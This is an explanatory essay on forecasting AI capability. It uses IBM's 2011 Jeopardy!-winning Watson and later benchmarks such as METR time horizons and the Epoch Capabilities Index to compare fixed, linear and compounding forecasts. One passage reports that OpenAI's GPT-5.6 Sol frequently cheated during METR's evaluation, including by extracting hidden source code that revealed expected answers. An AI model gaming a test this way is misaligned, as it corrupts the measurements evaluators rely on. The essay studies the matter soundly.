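# Forecasting AI capability ten years ahead: fixed ability, linear extrapolation and continued improvement

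## Watson in 2011 and three ways to picture its future

Forecasting AI capability means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at a stated future date. Anyone who picks a degree, funds a laboratory or drafts a law with machines in mind makes such a forecast, often without writing it down. Some people picture the system in front of them, perhaps slightly improved, and reason from its faults. Others take a fast trend and assume that it will simply go on. A forecast from 2011 is useful for studying both habits because its ten years are over, and in February of that year many people were forecasting from the same machine: Watson, the IBM computer that won the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*

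### The machine and the match

Watson was a question-answering system built by IBM and named after the company's founder, Thomas J. Watson. It took a question in ordinary English and returned one answer, rather than a list of documents as a search engine does, with an estimate of how likely that answer was to be right. The AI researcher David Ferrucci led the project and recalled that it took his team almost four years (Ferrucci 2013).

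*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how Watson's underlying method, DeepQA, handled a clue. The software first parsed the wording to work out what kind of thing the answer had to be. It then searched a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, with no connection to the web during play, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. A quick filter cut these to about a hundred, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the rest against further evidence. One counted the words a clue and a passage shared, another checked dates, and another checked geography. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the date check eliminated Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes. A statistical model trained on old clues with known answers combined the scores into a ranking and a confidence figure. The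 whole process took two hours per clue on a single processor, and three to five seconds when spread over 2,500 processor cores.

In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants face a board of thirty clues, in six categories of five. They compete to press a buzzer first, phrase their response as a question, and lose money if they are wrong, so a good player has to know when not to answer. The IBM team therefore measured both precision, the share of attempted clues that a system gets right, and percent answered, the share that it attempts. The team estimated that a champion-level machine would have to attempt roughly 70 percent of the clues, with precision above 80 percent, taking three seconds or less per clue.

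Watson's opponents were Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, another leading champion. They played on 14 January 2011 at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, and the show aired over three evenings, ending on 16 February. Watson and Rutter tied at $5,000 on the first evening, with Jennings on $2,000. By the end of the second evening, Watson had $35,734, Rutter $10,400 and Jennings $4,800. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600 (all scores from Markoff, 2011, *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*).

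The result overstates the gap in knowledge between Watson and its opponents. When its confidence was high, Watson could press the buzzer within about ten milliseconds, and in one round it buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues. IBM and the producers had also agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound, or that needed spoken instructions from the host. Watson also made some strange errors. When asked for a US city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero, it responded "Toronto", though its confidence was very low and it lost only the $947 it had staked. Ferrucci and colleagues had pointed out before the match that one or two games are too small a sample to measure question-answering ability. The team's tests on thousands of old clues are more useful to a forecaster than the match result.

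### Three forecasts from one starting point

Suppose a single number could measure how capable a system is, and that the number today is 10. A fixed-ability forecast assumes that the future system can do only what the present one can, so the number stays at 10. A straight-line forecast adds the same amount every year, here 2. A compounding forecast multiplies the number by the same factor every year, here √2, so that it doubles every two years. After *t* years the three values are 10, 10 + 2*t* and 10 × 2^(*t*/2).

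| Years from now | Fixed-ability | Straight-line | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 18 | 40 |
| 6 | 10 | 22 | 80 |
| 8 | 10 | 26 | 160 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 320 |

After two years, the straight-line and compounding columns might be hard to tell apart with a noisy measure, but after ten they differ by a factor of more than ten. Both columns can also be drawn from the same past data. If the number had been doubling every two years, it stood at 2.5 four years ago and has since gained an average of just under 2 a year. A forecaster could extend that average to get the straight-line column or extend the doubling to get the compounding one.

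People use "linear extrapolation" loosely to cover both of the first two columns. A flat line is technically a line, but the two kinds of forecast can be wrong in different ways and need different corrections. A fixed-ability forecast leaves out improvement altogether, and a record of past improvement is enough to show this. A straight-line forecast includes improvement but may be wrong to assume that the gains are the same each year. Checking this requires several measurements over a period long enough to reveal whether the yearly gains are growing.

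The doubling time is how long a compounding quantity takes to double, which is two years in the table. Small changes to it make a large difference to a ten-year forecast. With a doubling time of three years, the final figure would be about 101 instead of 320. An S-curve, also called a logistic or sigmoid curve, describes growth that compounds at first and then slows toward a ceiling. If the invented quantity had the same early growth rate but a ceiling of 100, it would reach 18 after two years, close to the compounding forecast's 20, but only 78 after ten.

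No single number captures ability, so a forecaster has to choose something to measure. One option is precision on quiz clues, but it cannot exceed 100 percent however good systems become. A newer measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a 50 percent success rate, or another stated rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a model with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

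### What commentators made of Watson

Pure fixed-ability forecasts are hard to find in print, because a careful writer seldom declares that nothing will improve. Writers instead judge the present machine, and readers can easily take that judgment for a forecast. The New Atlantis (2011), a journal of technology and society, published one such post on its Futurisms blog the day after the final broadcast. The post went through Watson's wrong responses and concluded that the machine was "essentially search engine technology" with a little language processing added. On this view, Watson made no progress toward a humanlike android and little toward the talking ship's computer of *Star Trek*.

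Most of that is a defensible judgment about 2011. The author also allowed that a computer might one day joke, but expected humour to be about the last thing AI would achieve. Someone makes the fixed-ability error when they answer a question about what computers will do in 2021 by listing the mistakes of 2011.

Martin Ford, who writes on automation and employment, took an equally modest view of Watson but reached a different conclusion in a *Fortune* column published on 15 February, while the match was still on the air. In *Will IBM's Watson put your job in jeopardy?*, Ford (2011) called Watson "a highly specialized application" and put general, humanlike AI at least decades away, if it was achievable at all. But he argued that nearly all jobs are specialised too, so applications like Watson would spread through large organisations as they became more versatile and affordable. He expected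 hardware to become dramatically faster and cheaper over the coming decade. He gave no rate for any of this, so the column is not a compounding forecast, but it does show that someone can have a low opinion of a current system and still expect improvement.

A forecast can also hold the ability fixed and change only the hardware it requires. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) asked how long it would be before a computer *Jeopardy!* champion could fit behind the podium. He used chess as a precedent. IBM's Deep Blue needed a large special-purpose machine to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but before long programs on desktop computers played about as well. This kind of forecast accounts for progress in hardware but doesn't address whether a later system could do anything new.

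### Kurzweil's linear and exponential views

The best-known argument that people forecast technology with the wrong curve comes from the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. He argues that most people hold an "intuitive linear view" of progress, while the record supports a "historical exponential view". In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) separates two expectations that later users of the phrase often blur. He writes that our ancestors expected the future to resemble their present, which is a fixed-ability forecast, while people today expect progress at the rate they have recently experienced. He calls this second expectation linear.

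He thinks people have this habit because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight and people remember recent years best. In his view, specialists also underestimate progress because they are absorbed in the difficulties of their current problem and overlook the better tools that the next generation will have. He gives the internet as an example. In the mid-1980s the network had tens of thousands of nodes, and engineers could add only a few thousand in a year. Because the total was doubling annually, ten years would multiply it by about a thousand, to tens of millions. In *Kurzweil's Law*, a talk from the same year, Kurzweil (2005) recommended studying the past twenty years, not only the past ten, for clues to the next ten.

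Data support the narrower claim that some measurable quantities in computing have compounded for long periods. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by price-performance, the amount of computing a fixed sum of money buys. He estimated that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

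The wider claim is that technological progress as a whole doubles its rate every decade, so that a century of progress "at today's rate" would take 25 calendar years. The evidence for this is much weaker. Nobody can measure years of progress directly, and any estimate depends on which inventions one chooses as milestones. The 25-year figure also rests on generous arithmetic, because it credits each decade with the speed reached at its end. Ten years at double today's speed, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 100 years of progress. If the speed instead rises smoothly and doubles each decade, 25 years yield about 67. Kurzweil also believes that the acceleration is itself accelerating, which would raise the total, but that is a further assumption.

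Critics have disputed both the curve and what it measures. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a student page at Stanford University, relays physicist Theodore Modis's objection that growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, with world population and oil production as examples. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that humanlike AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the scientific understanding required to write that software was unlikely to arrive by 2045.

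Kurzweil warns against applying exponential growth too aggressively, citing investors in the railway boom of the 1830s and the internet bubble of the late 1990s, but he has made the same mistake. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil thought fifty years absurdly long and wrote in 2005 that such drugs would be available in five to ten years, but by 2015 no drug on the market did that.

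### Product, method and field

Much of the disagreement about Watson's future comes from people using one name for different things. A forecast can be about the product IBM built and tuned for *Jeopardy!*, the technical method behind it, called DeepQA, or what any system in the field will be able to do, whoever builds it and whatever method they use.

A product improves only while somebody works on it. If a company abandons a machine, a fixed-ability forecast for that machine is correct. IBM executives told Markoff that a physician's assistant based on Watson might be ready in as little as 18 months. This was a product forecast, so it depended on budgets and partners as well as on science.

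Methods can remain useful after the machines that introduced them are obsolete. In 2008 the DeepQA team spent a few weeks adding components for a different question-answering test. After retraining, the system's accuracy on that test rose from about 35 percent to over 60 percent. But the gains from a method can also shrink over time. By 2010 Ferrucci and colleagues reported that progress on *Jeopardy!* clues was slowing because the remaining problems were either very hard or very narrow. A forecaster looking only at DeepQA would have had good reason to draw an S-curve, with progress leveling off.

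A field can keep improving even as each method within it slows. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argues that a method delivers exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then another takes over. Computing hardware progressed this way, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. The history of hardware does not guarantee that a new method will emerge in time in every field. In question answering one did, and the systems in wide use in 2026 are large neural networks trained on text, a different method from DeepQA.

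In *Watson*, Goertzel (2011), himself an AI researcher, judged the machine separately from the field. He thought it was far from human-level AI but still felt some pride for the field. Others drew conclusions about the field from its products. The Stanford students, for example, call Watson a "one-trick pony" and treat the narrowness of such systems as a reason to doubt that general AI is near. Ferrucci told Markoff that the goal was the *Star Trek* computer, with its follow-up questions, and the New Atlantis author denied that Watson had brought it much closer. Both could be right if the field reached that goal without building on DeepQA.

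People also make the opposite mistake when they assume that a general trend in computing will apply to one particular machine. Moving Watson from one processor to 2,500 cores cut its response time from hours to seconds, but more cores alone would not have stopped it from answering "Toronto".

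## Measuring how fast a system has been improving

Every forecast except a fixed-ability one needs a past rate of improvement, and the rate for IBM's Watson is easier to find than most. From December 2007 to April 2010, the team tested successive versions on *Jeopardy!* clues it had kept out of development.

### Watson's record from 2007 to 2010

The team could set the confidence threshold above which Watson attempted a clue. Raising it lowers the percent answered and normally raises precision, because the system skips the clues where its confidence is lowest. A precision figure therefore means little without the percent answered. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of two imaginary systems that both have the right answer to 40 percent of clues. One has perfect confidence estimates, so it gets 80 percent right when it answers only half the clues. The other has useless estimates and stays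 at 40 percent however few clues it attempts. Precision can thus rise because a system finds more right answers or because it gets better at spotting its wrong ones. Accuracy, which is precision when the system has to answer every clue, measures only the first.

The team started with PIQUANT, a question-answering system that four people at IBM had spent six years developing. After four weeks of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*, it got 13 percent of 500 randomly chosen clues right when it had to answer them all. Ferrucci put the figure at 14 percent in a 2011 talk, according to *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011). Even on the 5 percent of clues it was most confident about, its precision was only 47 percent. The team adopted the DeepQA design in late 2007, and by the end of 2008 it had reached about 70 percent precision when answering 70 percent of clues. By 2010, precision at the same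 answer rate was about 85 percent. This last figure dates from approximately April 2010, the date of the last version on the team's progress chart.

Accuracy on all clues rose from 13 percent for PIQUANT to just over 50 percent for DeepQA in mid-2008 and somewhere near 67 percent in 2010. The 85 percent figure can't be compared with PIQUANT's 13 percent because it covers only the easiest 70 percent of clues. The gain is large, and it is not noise. The team charted its progress on more than 2,000 clues. Answering 70 percent of them gives at least 1,400 attempts, so chance would rarely shift a precision of 85 percent by more than two points.

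Watson's test results are hard to compare with those of human players, because contestants can answer only when they win the race to the buzzer, and the team's tests left the buzzer out. In nearly 2,000 past games, winners typically answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues and got 85 to 95 percent of those right. During his winning streak, Ken Jennings answered 62 percent on average and got 92 percent of those right. Watson answered 70 percent in the tests and got 85 percent of those right, which looks better than almost any of the human results. In practice games against former contestants, Watson was winning 64 percent of the time, and Ferrucci and colleagues thought it still had to improve before it could face the best.

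In 2010 the team also repeated its 2008 experiment in adapting DeepQA to questions from TREC, a long-running research competition in text retrieval. This time DeepQA's accuracy was 51 percent before adaptation and 67 percent after. The figures before adaptation are more useful to a forecaster because they measure progress on questions that the team had not been tuning the system for. They rose from about 35 to 51 percent in two years, so at least some of the progress on *Jeopardy!* clues was progress in answering questions generally.

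### Percentages and log-odds

The two precision figures are 15 percentage points and about 16 months apart. A straight line through them reaches 100 percent in August 2011 and an impossible 115 percent by the end of 2012.

One remedy is to work with log-odds. A system with 70 percent precision gets 2.33 answers right for every one it gets wrong, and a system with 85 percent precision gets 5.67 right. The log-odds of a score *p* is the natural logarithm of this ratio, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It is zero at 50 percent, 0.85 at 70 percent and 1.73 at 85 percent, and it has no limit in either direction. A forecaster can extend a straight line in log-odds indefinitely and convert the result back to a percentage, which will always be below 100.

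The table below extends Watson's record on both scales, first at the past pace and then at half that pace after April 2010. The halving is an invented figure to represent the slowdown in recent months that Ferrucci and colleagues mentioned.

| Date | Percentage points, same pace | Log-odds, same pace | Percentage points, half pace | Log-odds, half pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2008 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
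| April 2010 | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| August 2011 | 100% | 93% | 92.5% | 90% |
| December 2012 | 115% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

If progress slows, a straight-line forecast of a percentage score still reaches 100 percent, but later. Extrapolating on the log-odds scale also gives a lower forecast when progress slows, but the forecast always stays between 0 and 100 percent.

The table also suggests that percentage gains may shrink just because scores are nearing the ceiling, even if progress hasn't slowed. If its log-odds kept rising at the same rate, Watson would gain 15 percentage points in the first 16 months, 8 in the next 16 and 4 in the 16 after that. But the team's progress did slow. Log-odds rose by at least 1.9 from PIQUANT in early 2007 to DeepQA in mid-2008, and by less than half as much over the next two years or so, although the first period includes a one-off gain from replacing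 the whole design. Ferrucci and colleagues separate "some early jumps" from the steady progress that followed, and a forecaster who averaged the two would be assuming another redesign.

Log-odds also have a weakness, because they treat 100 percent as the ceiling on accuracy when a system's actual ceiling may be lower. Watson could choose only among the candidate answers its search produced, and the top 250 candidates included the right answer for about 85 percent of clues. Better scoring programs alone could not have raised accuracy above that.

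People still fit exponential curves to capped scores. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post from March 2026, criticizes four charts that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, had published as evidence of exponential progress. One chart showed scores on GDPval, which compares AI models with human experts on work tasks. Its fitted curve doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100 percent in late April, which the post correctly says is impossible. But scores on a capped test have to level off near the top however fast the systems are improving, so the post is wrong to treat the smaller recent gains as evidence that AI progress is slowing. The last gain on the chart, from 71 to 83 percent, roughly doubled the odds of success, from about 2.4 to 1 to about 4.9 to 1.

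### How time horizons produce doublings

Time horizons have no such ceiling, because a task can always be longer. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. METR gives the same tasks to skilled people and to AI models. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check all the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it. Each model attempts each task six times.

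The next step is to fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to task length. In the version that METR first used, the log-odds of success on a task that takes a person time *t* are

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

Here *α* measures the model's overall performance, and *β* is how much its log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2^(*α*/*β*). If *β* is the same across models, raising *α* by *β* doubles the horizon. The next table shows an invented series of models that improve by equal steps, with *β* at 0.5 and time in hours.

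| Log-odds on one-hour tasks | Success on one-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2 hours |
| 1.0 | 73% | 4 hours |
| 1.5 | 82% | 8 hours |
| 2.0 | 88% | 16 hours |
| 2.5 | 92% | 32 hours |

All three columns describe the same models, but progress looks linear in the first, slowing in the second and exponential in the third. A claim about the shape of AI progress therefore means little without a stated scale.

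This does not mean that METR's doublings are an artefact. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that release dates play no part in fitting the curves. Models could have improved by smaller and smaller steps each year, and the horizons would then have grown more slowly than an exponential. That they have kept doubling is a finding about the models. (The fit of different curves to this record is a matter for a later section.)

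Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling of the time horizon represents an equal gain in ability. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. They found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their statistical model also predicted held-out results better than the standard one did. A forecaster who measures the pace of doubling while AI models' horizons are in that 2-to-30-minute range will overestimate how fast the models are improving.

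The measured rate of improvement also depends on the success rate chosen. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces METR's figures for two models that the AI company Anthropic released about three months apart. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 4.9 to 12 hours, a factor of 2.4, while the 80 percent horizon rose from 49 to 70 minutes, a factor of 1.4. All four numbers have wide uncertainty, but someone who needs reliable work might have seen much less improvement than the change in the 50 percent horizon would imply.

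The people METR timed came to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, so a colleague who knew the project might need far less time. Success rates can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on each 2-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

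### How composite indices get their units

A single test covers a limited range of difficulty. GPT-2 and the far more capable GPT-4 would both score zero on very hard mathematics, and two recent models might both get nearly full marks on easy language puzzles. Composite indices try to solve this by combining many tests into one scale that covers a wider range of difficulty.

The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which again relies on an S-shaped curve. They suppose that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

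score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)).

The function σ converts log-odds back into a percentage, and *a* is a separate slope for each test. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Many models had taken several of the same tests, and these overlaps put all the models and tests on one scale, much as chess ratings allow comparisons between players who have never met.

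The scores don't determine where zero lies or how big a unit is. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope, for example, would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues settled this by giving one older test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Percentage differences depend on where zero is placed, so these values don't mean that GPT-5 is 66 percent more capable. Epoch's published index is scaled differently.

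On this scale, the best models improved linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues found that capability tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizons, with an *R*² of 0.85. Under their conversion formula, the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 correspond to a rise in time horizon from about four minutes to about three hours. A gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that grows more than sevenfold a year, doubling roughly every four months. Linear progress on the index is therefore broadly consistent with exponential growth in the time horizon.

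Differences on the index are safer than ratios, but they still depend on the assumptions that every test follows the same basic S-shape and that a single number can sum up each model. Ho and colleagues concede that the second assumption is false. For example, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse than predicted on one that used images.

In November 2026, METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said this suggested that two years of progress had happened in one. That follows only if a one-unit gain near the top of the index represents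 as much progress as a one-unit gain lower down. METR had other evidence for the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Whether any scale measures ability itself

A more basic objection to all these charts is that test scores may not measure ability in equal steps, so they can't establish whether ability is growing steadily or speeding up. A rise of one degree means the same at 10°C as at 30°C, but a rise of one point on a test may not mean the same gain in ability at every score. If one model beats another on a good range of tests, it is probably more able, but the scores don't show by how much. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another would keep the models in the same order but could turn a straight line into a curve.

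The time people need for a task plausibly grows exponentially with its difficulty. A student might solve one exercise in a minute and need a week for another a few chapters later. Steady progress in the difficulty of tasks AI can do would then appear as repeated doublings of the time horizon, and the exponential trend would reflect how human working time scales as much as how AI improves. Treating the horizon itself as ability is less plausible, because Claude Opus 4.6's gain of about 7 hours over Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours, would then count for more than all earlier progress in AI.

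Composite indices have a similar problem. Researchers write new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time, and many recent tests cover coding and mathematics, which developers have worked hard to improve. Adding many such tests at once can make the index rise faster even if general ability is not improving any faster. The focus on coding and mathematics could also explain some of the agreement between the index and the time horizon, since both depend heavily on similar tasks.

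One reply is that a forecast can be about performance on specific tasks rather than ability. "By the end of 2028, some model will complete half of a given set of week-long programming tasks" will turn out true or false however ability is defined. The choice of scale still affects the forecast, as the forecasts of 93 and 100 percent for Watson in August 2011 show. To help choose a scale, a forecaster can set aside the most recent results, extend the earlier ones on each scale and see which comes closer. Ho and colleagues did something similar when they fitted their conversion to about 60 percent of the models and checked it on the others.

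I think the objection defeats claims that AI has become some number of times more capable, and most claims that its ability is accelerating. It is a much weaker objection to forecasts of when AI will be able to do specific tasks. A separate problem with those forecasts is that the tasks may be unlike the work people care about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing.

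### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Watson's testers could always find more clues that it got wrong, but METR has had more trouble finding tasks that models fail. The tasks in its 2026 suite took people from a few minutes to about a day. In May of that year, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success curve falls to 50 percent is at or beyond the edge of the data, and the estimate of that length depends on a handful of results.

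A month later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50 percent horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the longest tasks, and the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out.

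The highest reading is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of between four and five doublings. At one doubling every four months, changing only the scoring rule makes as much difference as about a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but because the assessment relies partly on the trend, a forecaster can't use it as new evidence that the trend has continued.

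A saturated benchmark can still provide a lower bound, which is sometimes enough to score a forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, tests how long a task Astra, a newer OpenAI model, can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra came close to the top of the task suite, so its testers could only place the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. Earlier that year, the same researchers' median prediction was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and the 8-minute lower bound was already above that.

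The obvious solution is to add harder tasks, but this changes the test. When METR moved to a larger suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some older models were no longer available (METR, 2026). Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. If no models had been measured on both suites, it would have been impossible to tell whether a jump in the chart came from the models or from the tasks.

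METR extended its tests again in an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

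## Scoring the 2011 forecast of Watson on a personal computer

In a letter dated 13 February 2011, the day before Watson's match began to air, Ray Kurzweil forecast when smaller machines would be able to do the work that Watson did on 90 servers. He assumed that the price-performance of computing would keep doubling in less than a year. He expected a single server to be enough in about seven years, around 2018, and a personal computer in about ten, around 2021.

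### Ninety servers and six and a half doublings

Fitting the computing power of 90 servers into one takes about 6.5 doublings (log₂ 90). At one doubling a year, that is six and a half years, close to Kurzweil's seven. His ten years for a personal computer allow another three and a half doublings, so he implicitly assumed that a personal computer has about an eleventh of the power of one of Watson's servers.

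The price of the hardware also supports the forecast's arithmetic. Tony Pearson, a consultant at IBM, estimated that Watson's hardware cost about $3 million. Ten doublings would divide this by 1,024, to about $2,900, roughly the price of a good personal computer. The forecast therefore depends on the doubling time. The table shows how the dates change with it, counting 6.5 doublings for one server and ten for a personal computer.

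| Doubling time | One server | Personal computer | Cost of Watson's computing power in February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2017 | 2021 | $2,900 |
| 1.5 years | 2020 | 2026 | $30,000 |
| 2 years | 2024 | 2031 | $94,000 |
| 2.46 years | 2027 | 2035 | $179,000 |

The last row uses a rate that Epoch AI later measured. If each doubling takes one year longer than forecast, a personal computer will be able to run Watson ten years later than forecast, because the forecast depends on ten doublings.

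### The chess precedent

Kurzweil, like Aaronson, took chess as his precedent. Deep Blue ran on 30 general-purpose processors and 480 special chess chips when it beat Kasparov in 1997, according to IBM's white paper *Watson – A System Designed for Answers* (2011). Five years later, the program Deep Fritz played at the same level on eight personal computers. The Robot Report's *The Next 7-10 Years of IBM's Watson* (2011), which relays Kurzweil's comparison from *The Economist*, attributes the reduction in hardware to price-performance doubling every 18 months and to programmers finding much better ways for chess software to decide which lines of play to ignore.

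Five years at that pace is 3.3 doublings, so hardware progress would have made an equally powerful machine about ten times cheaper. Any saving beyond that came from better software or from replacing special chips with mass-produced ones. We can't separate these two causes, because a chip that can only play chess isn't equivalent to any fixed number of ordinary processors. It is also hard to verify that the two machines played equally well, because IBM dismantled Deep Blue after the match, before it had played enough games to earn a rating.

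Deep Fritz was a different program from Deep Blue and chose moves differently. The precedent therefore supports a forecast that an ability will become available on inexpensive computers more than a forecast that a particular system will run on them.

### Why Watson could answer in three seconds

Watson's response time fell from two hours to about three seconds during the project, almost entirely because it ran on more machines. The drop is therefore weak evidence of very fast progress in computing. IBM Research (2010) gave the two-hour figure for a single 2.6 GHz processor core. The finished system had 2,880 cores, and two hours of work divided evenly among them takes 2.5 seconds.

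The cores in the finished system were somewhat faster, at 3.55 GHz, and the team also optimised the software. Those gains helped offset the time that any large cluster loses to coordination. IT Jungle reported that Watson first ran on a few racks of IBM's Blue Gene/P supercomputer. IBM later moved it to the mid-range Power 750 servers it used in the match.

IBM could divide the work among cores because parts of Watson's method can run at the same time. One core can check the dates for one candidate answer while another checks the geography for a different one. Dividing the work doesn't reduce the total amount, however. A personal computer with eight cores as fast as the one in IBM's two-hour test would need 15 minutes per clue, and each core would have to become 300 times faster to bring that down to three seconds. Someone who extrapolated from Watson's response times would have been projecting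 IBM's spending on hardware.

### What a dollar of computing bought from 2011 to 2021

Epoch AI measured price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, using 470 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. GPUs are now the usual hardware for AI. Their price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent interval of 2.24 to 2.72. Among 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used in machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, but the small sample made the interval wider, from 1.54 to 3.13. Epoch judged a doubling time below two years or above three implausible.

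Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found similar rates for one company's products from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 31 to 41 percent a year, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, doubling every 2.0 to 2.5 years. The two-year case was therefore the nearest of the three (1, 1.5 and 2 years), though probably still a little fast. (Epoch has found a doubling time of 1.7 years for spending on AI chips since 2023.) At Epoch's rate for all GPUs, price-performance grows by a factor of about 17 in ten years, while Kurzweil's forecast needed a factor of about 1,000.

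Watson ran on general-purpose processors rather than GPUs, and one figure for how fast the prices of those processors fell is more favourable to the forecast. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate by Byrne and colleagues that prices for Intel's processors fell by 42 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. If that figure already allows for improvements in performance, price-performance doubled about every 1.3 years. But the series covers only the first two or three years of the forecast, and even at that rate a personal computer able to run Watson would not have arrived until 2024.

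A forecaster could have known in 2011 that a doubling time of one year was optimistic. Epoch's list of earlier estimates includes 1.6 years from the economist William Nordhaus in 2001, and 1.7 or 2.3 years from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2008, depending on how they counted calculations. None of the price-performance estimates on the list is below 1.5 years. Using Nordhaus's figure would have moved the forecast date for Watson on a personal computer from 2021 to 2027.

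By another measure, peak speed, the forecast looks almost right. Watson's servers could together perform about 80 trillion operations a second. *High Performance Computing and Computational Intelligence Applications with MultiChaos Perspective* (2022) gives 35.6 trillion for the RTX 3090, a graphics card for desktop computers, so one card had nearly half of Watson's peak speed by 2021. However, the card's figure is for less precise arithmetic than supercomputer ratings normally use. A GPU also reaches its peak only when it does the same operation on many numbers at once. Watson consisted of many different programs for analysing text, which would have needed rewriting to run on a graphics card.

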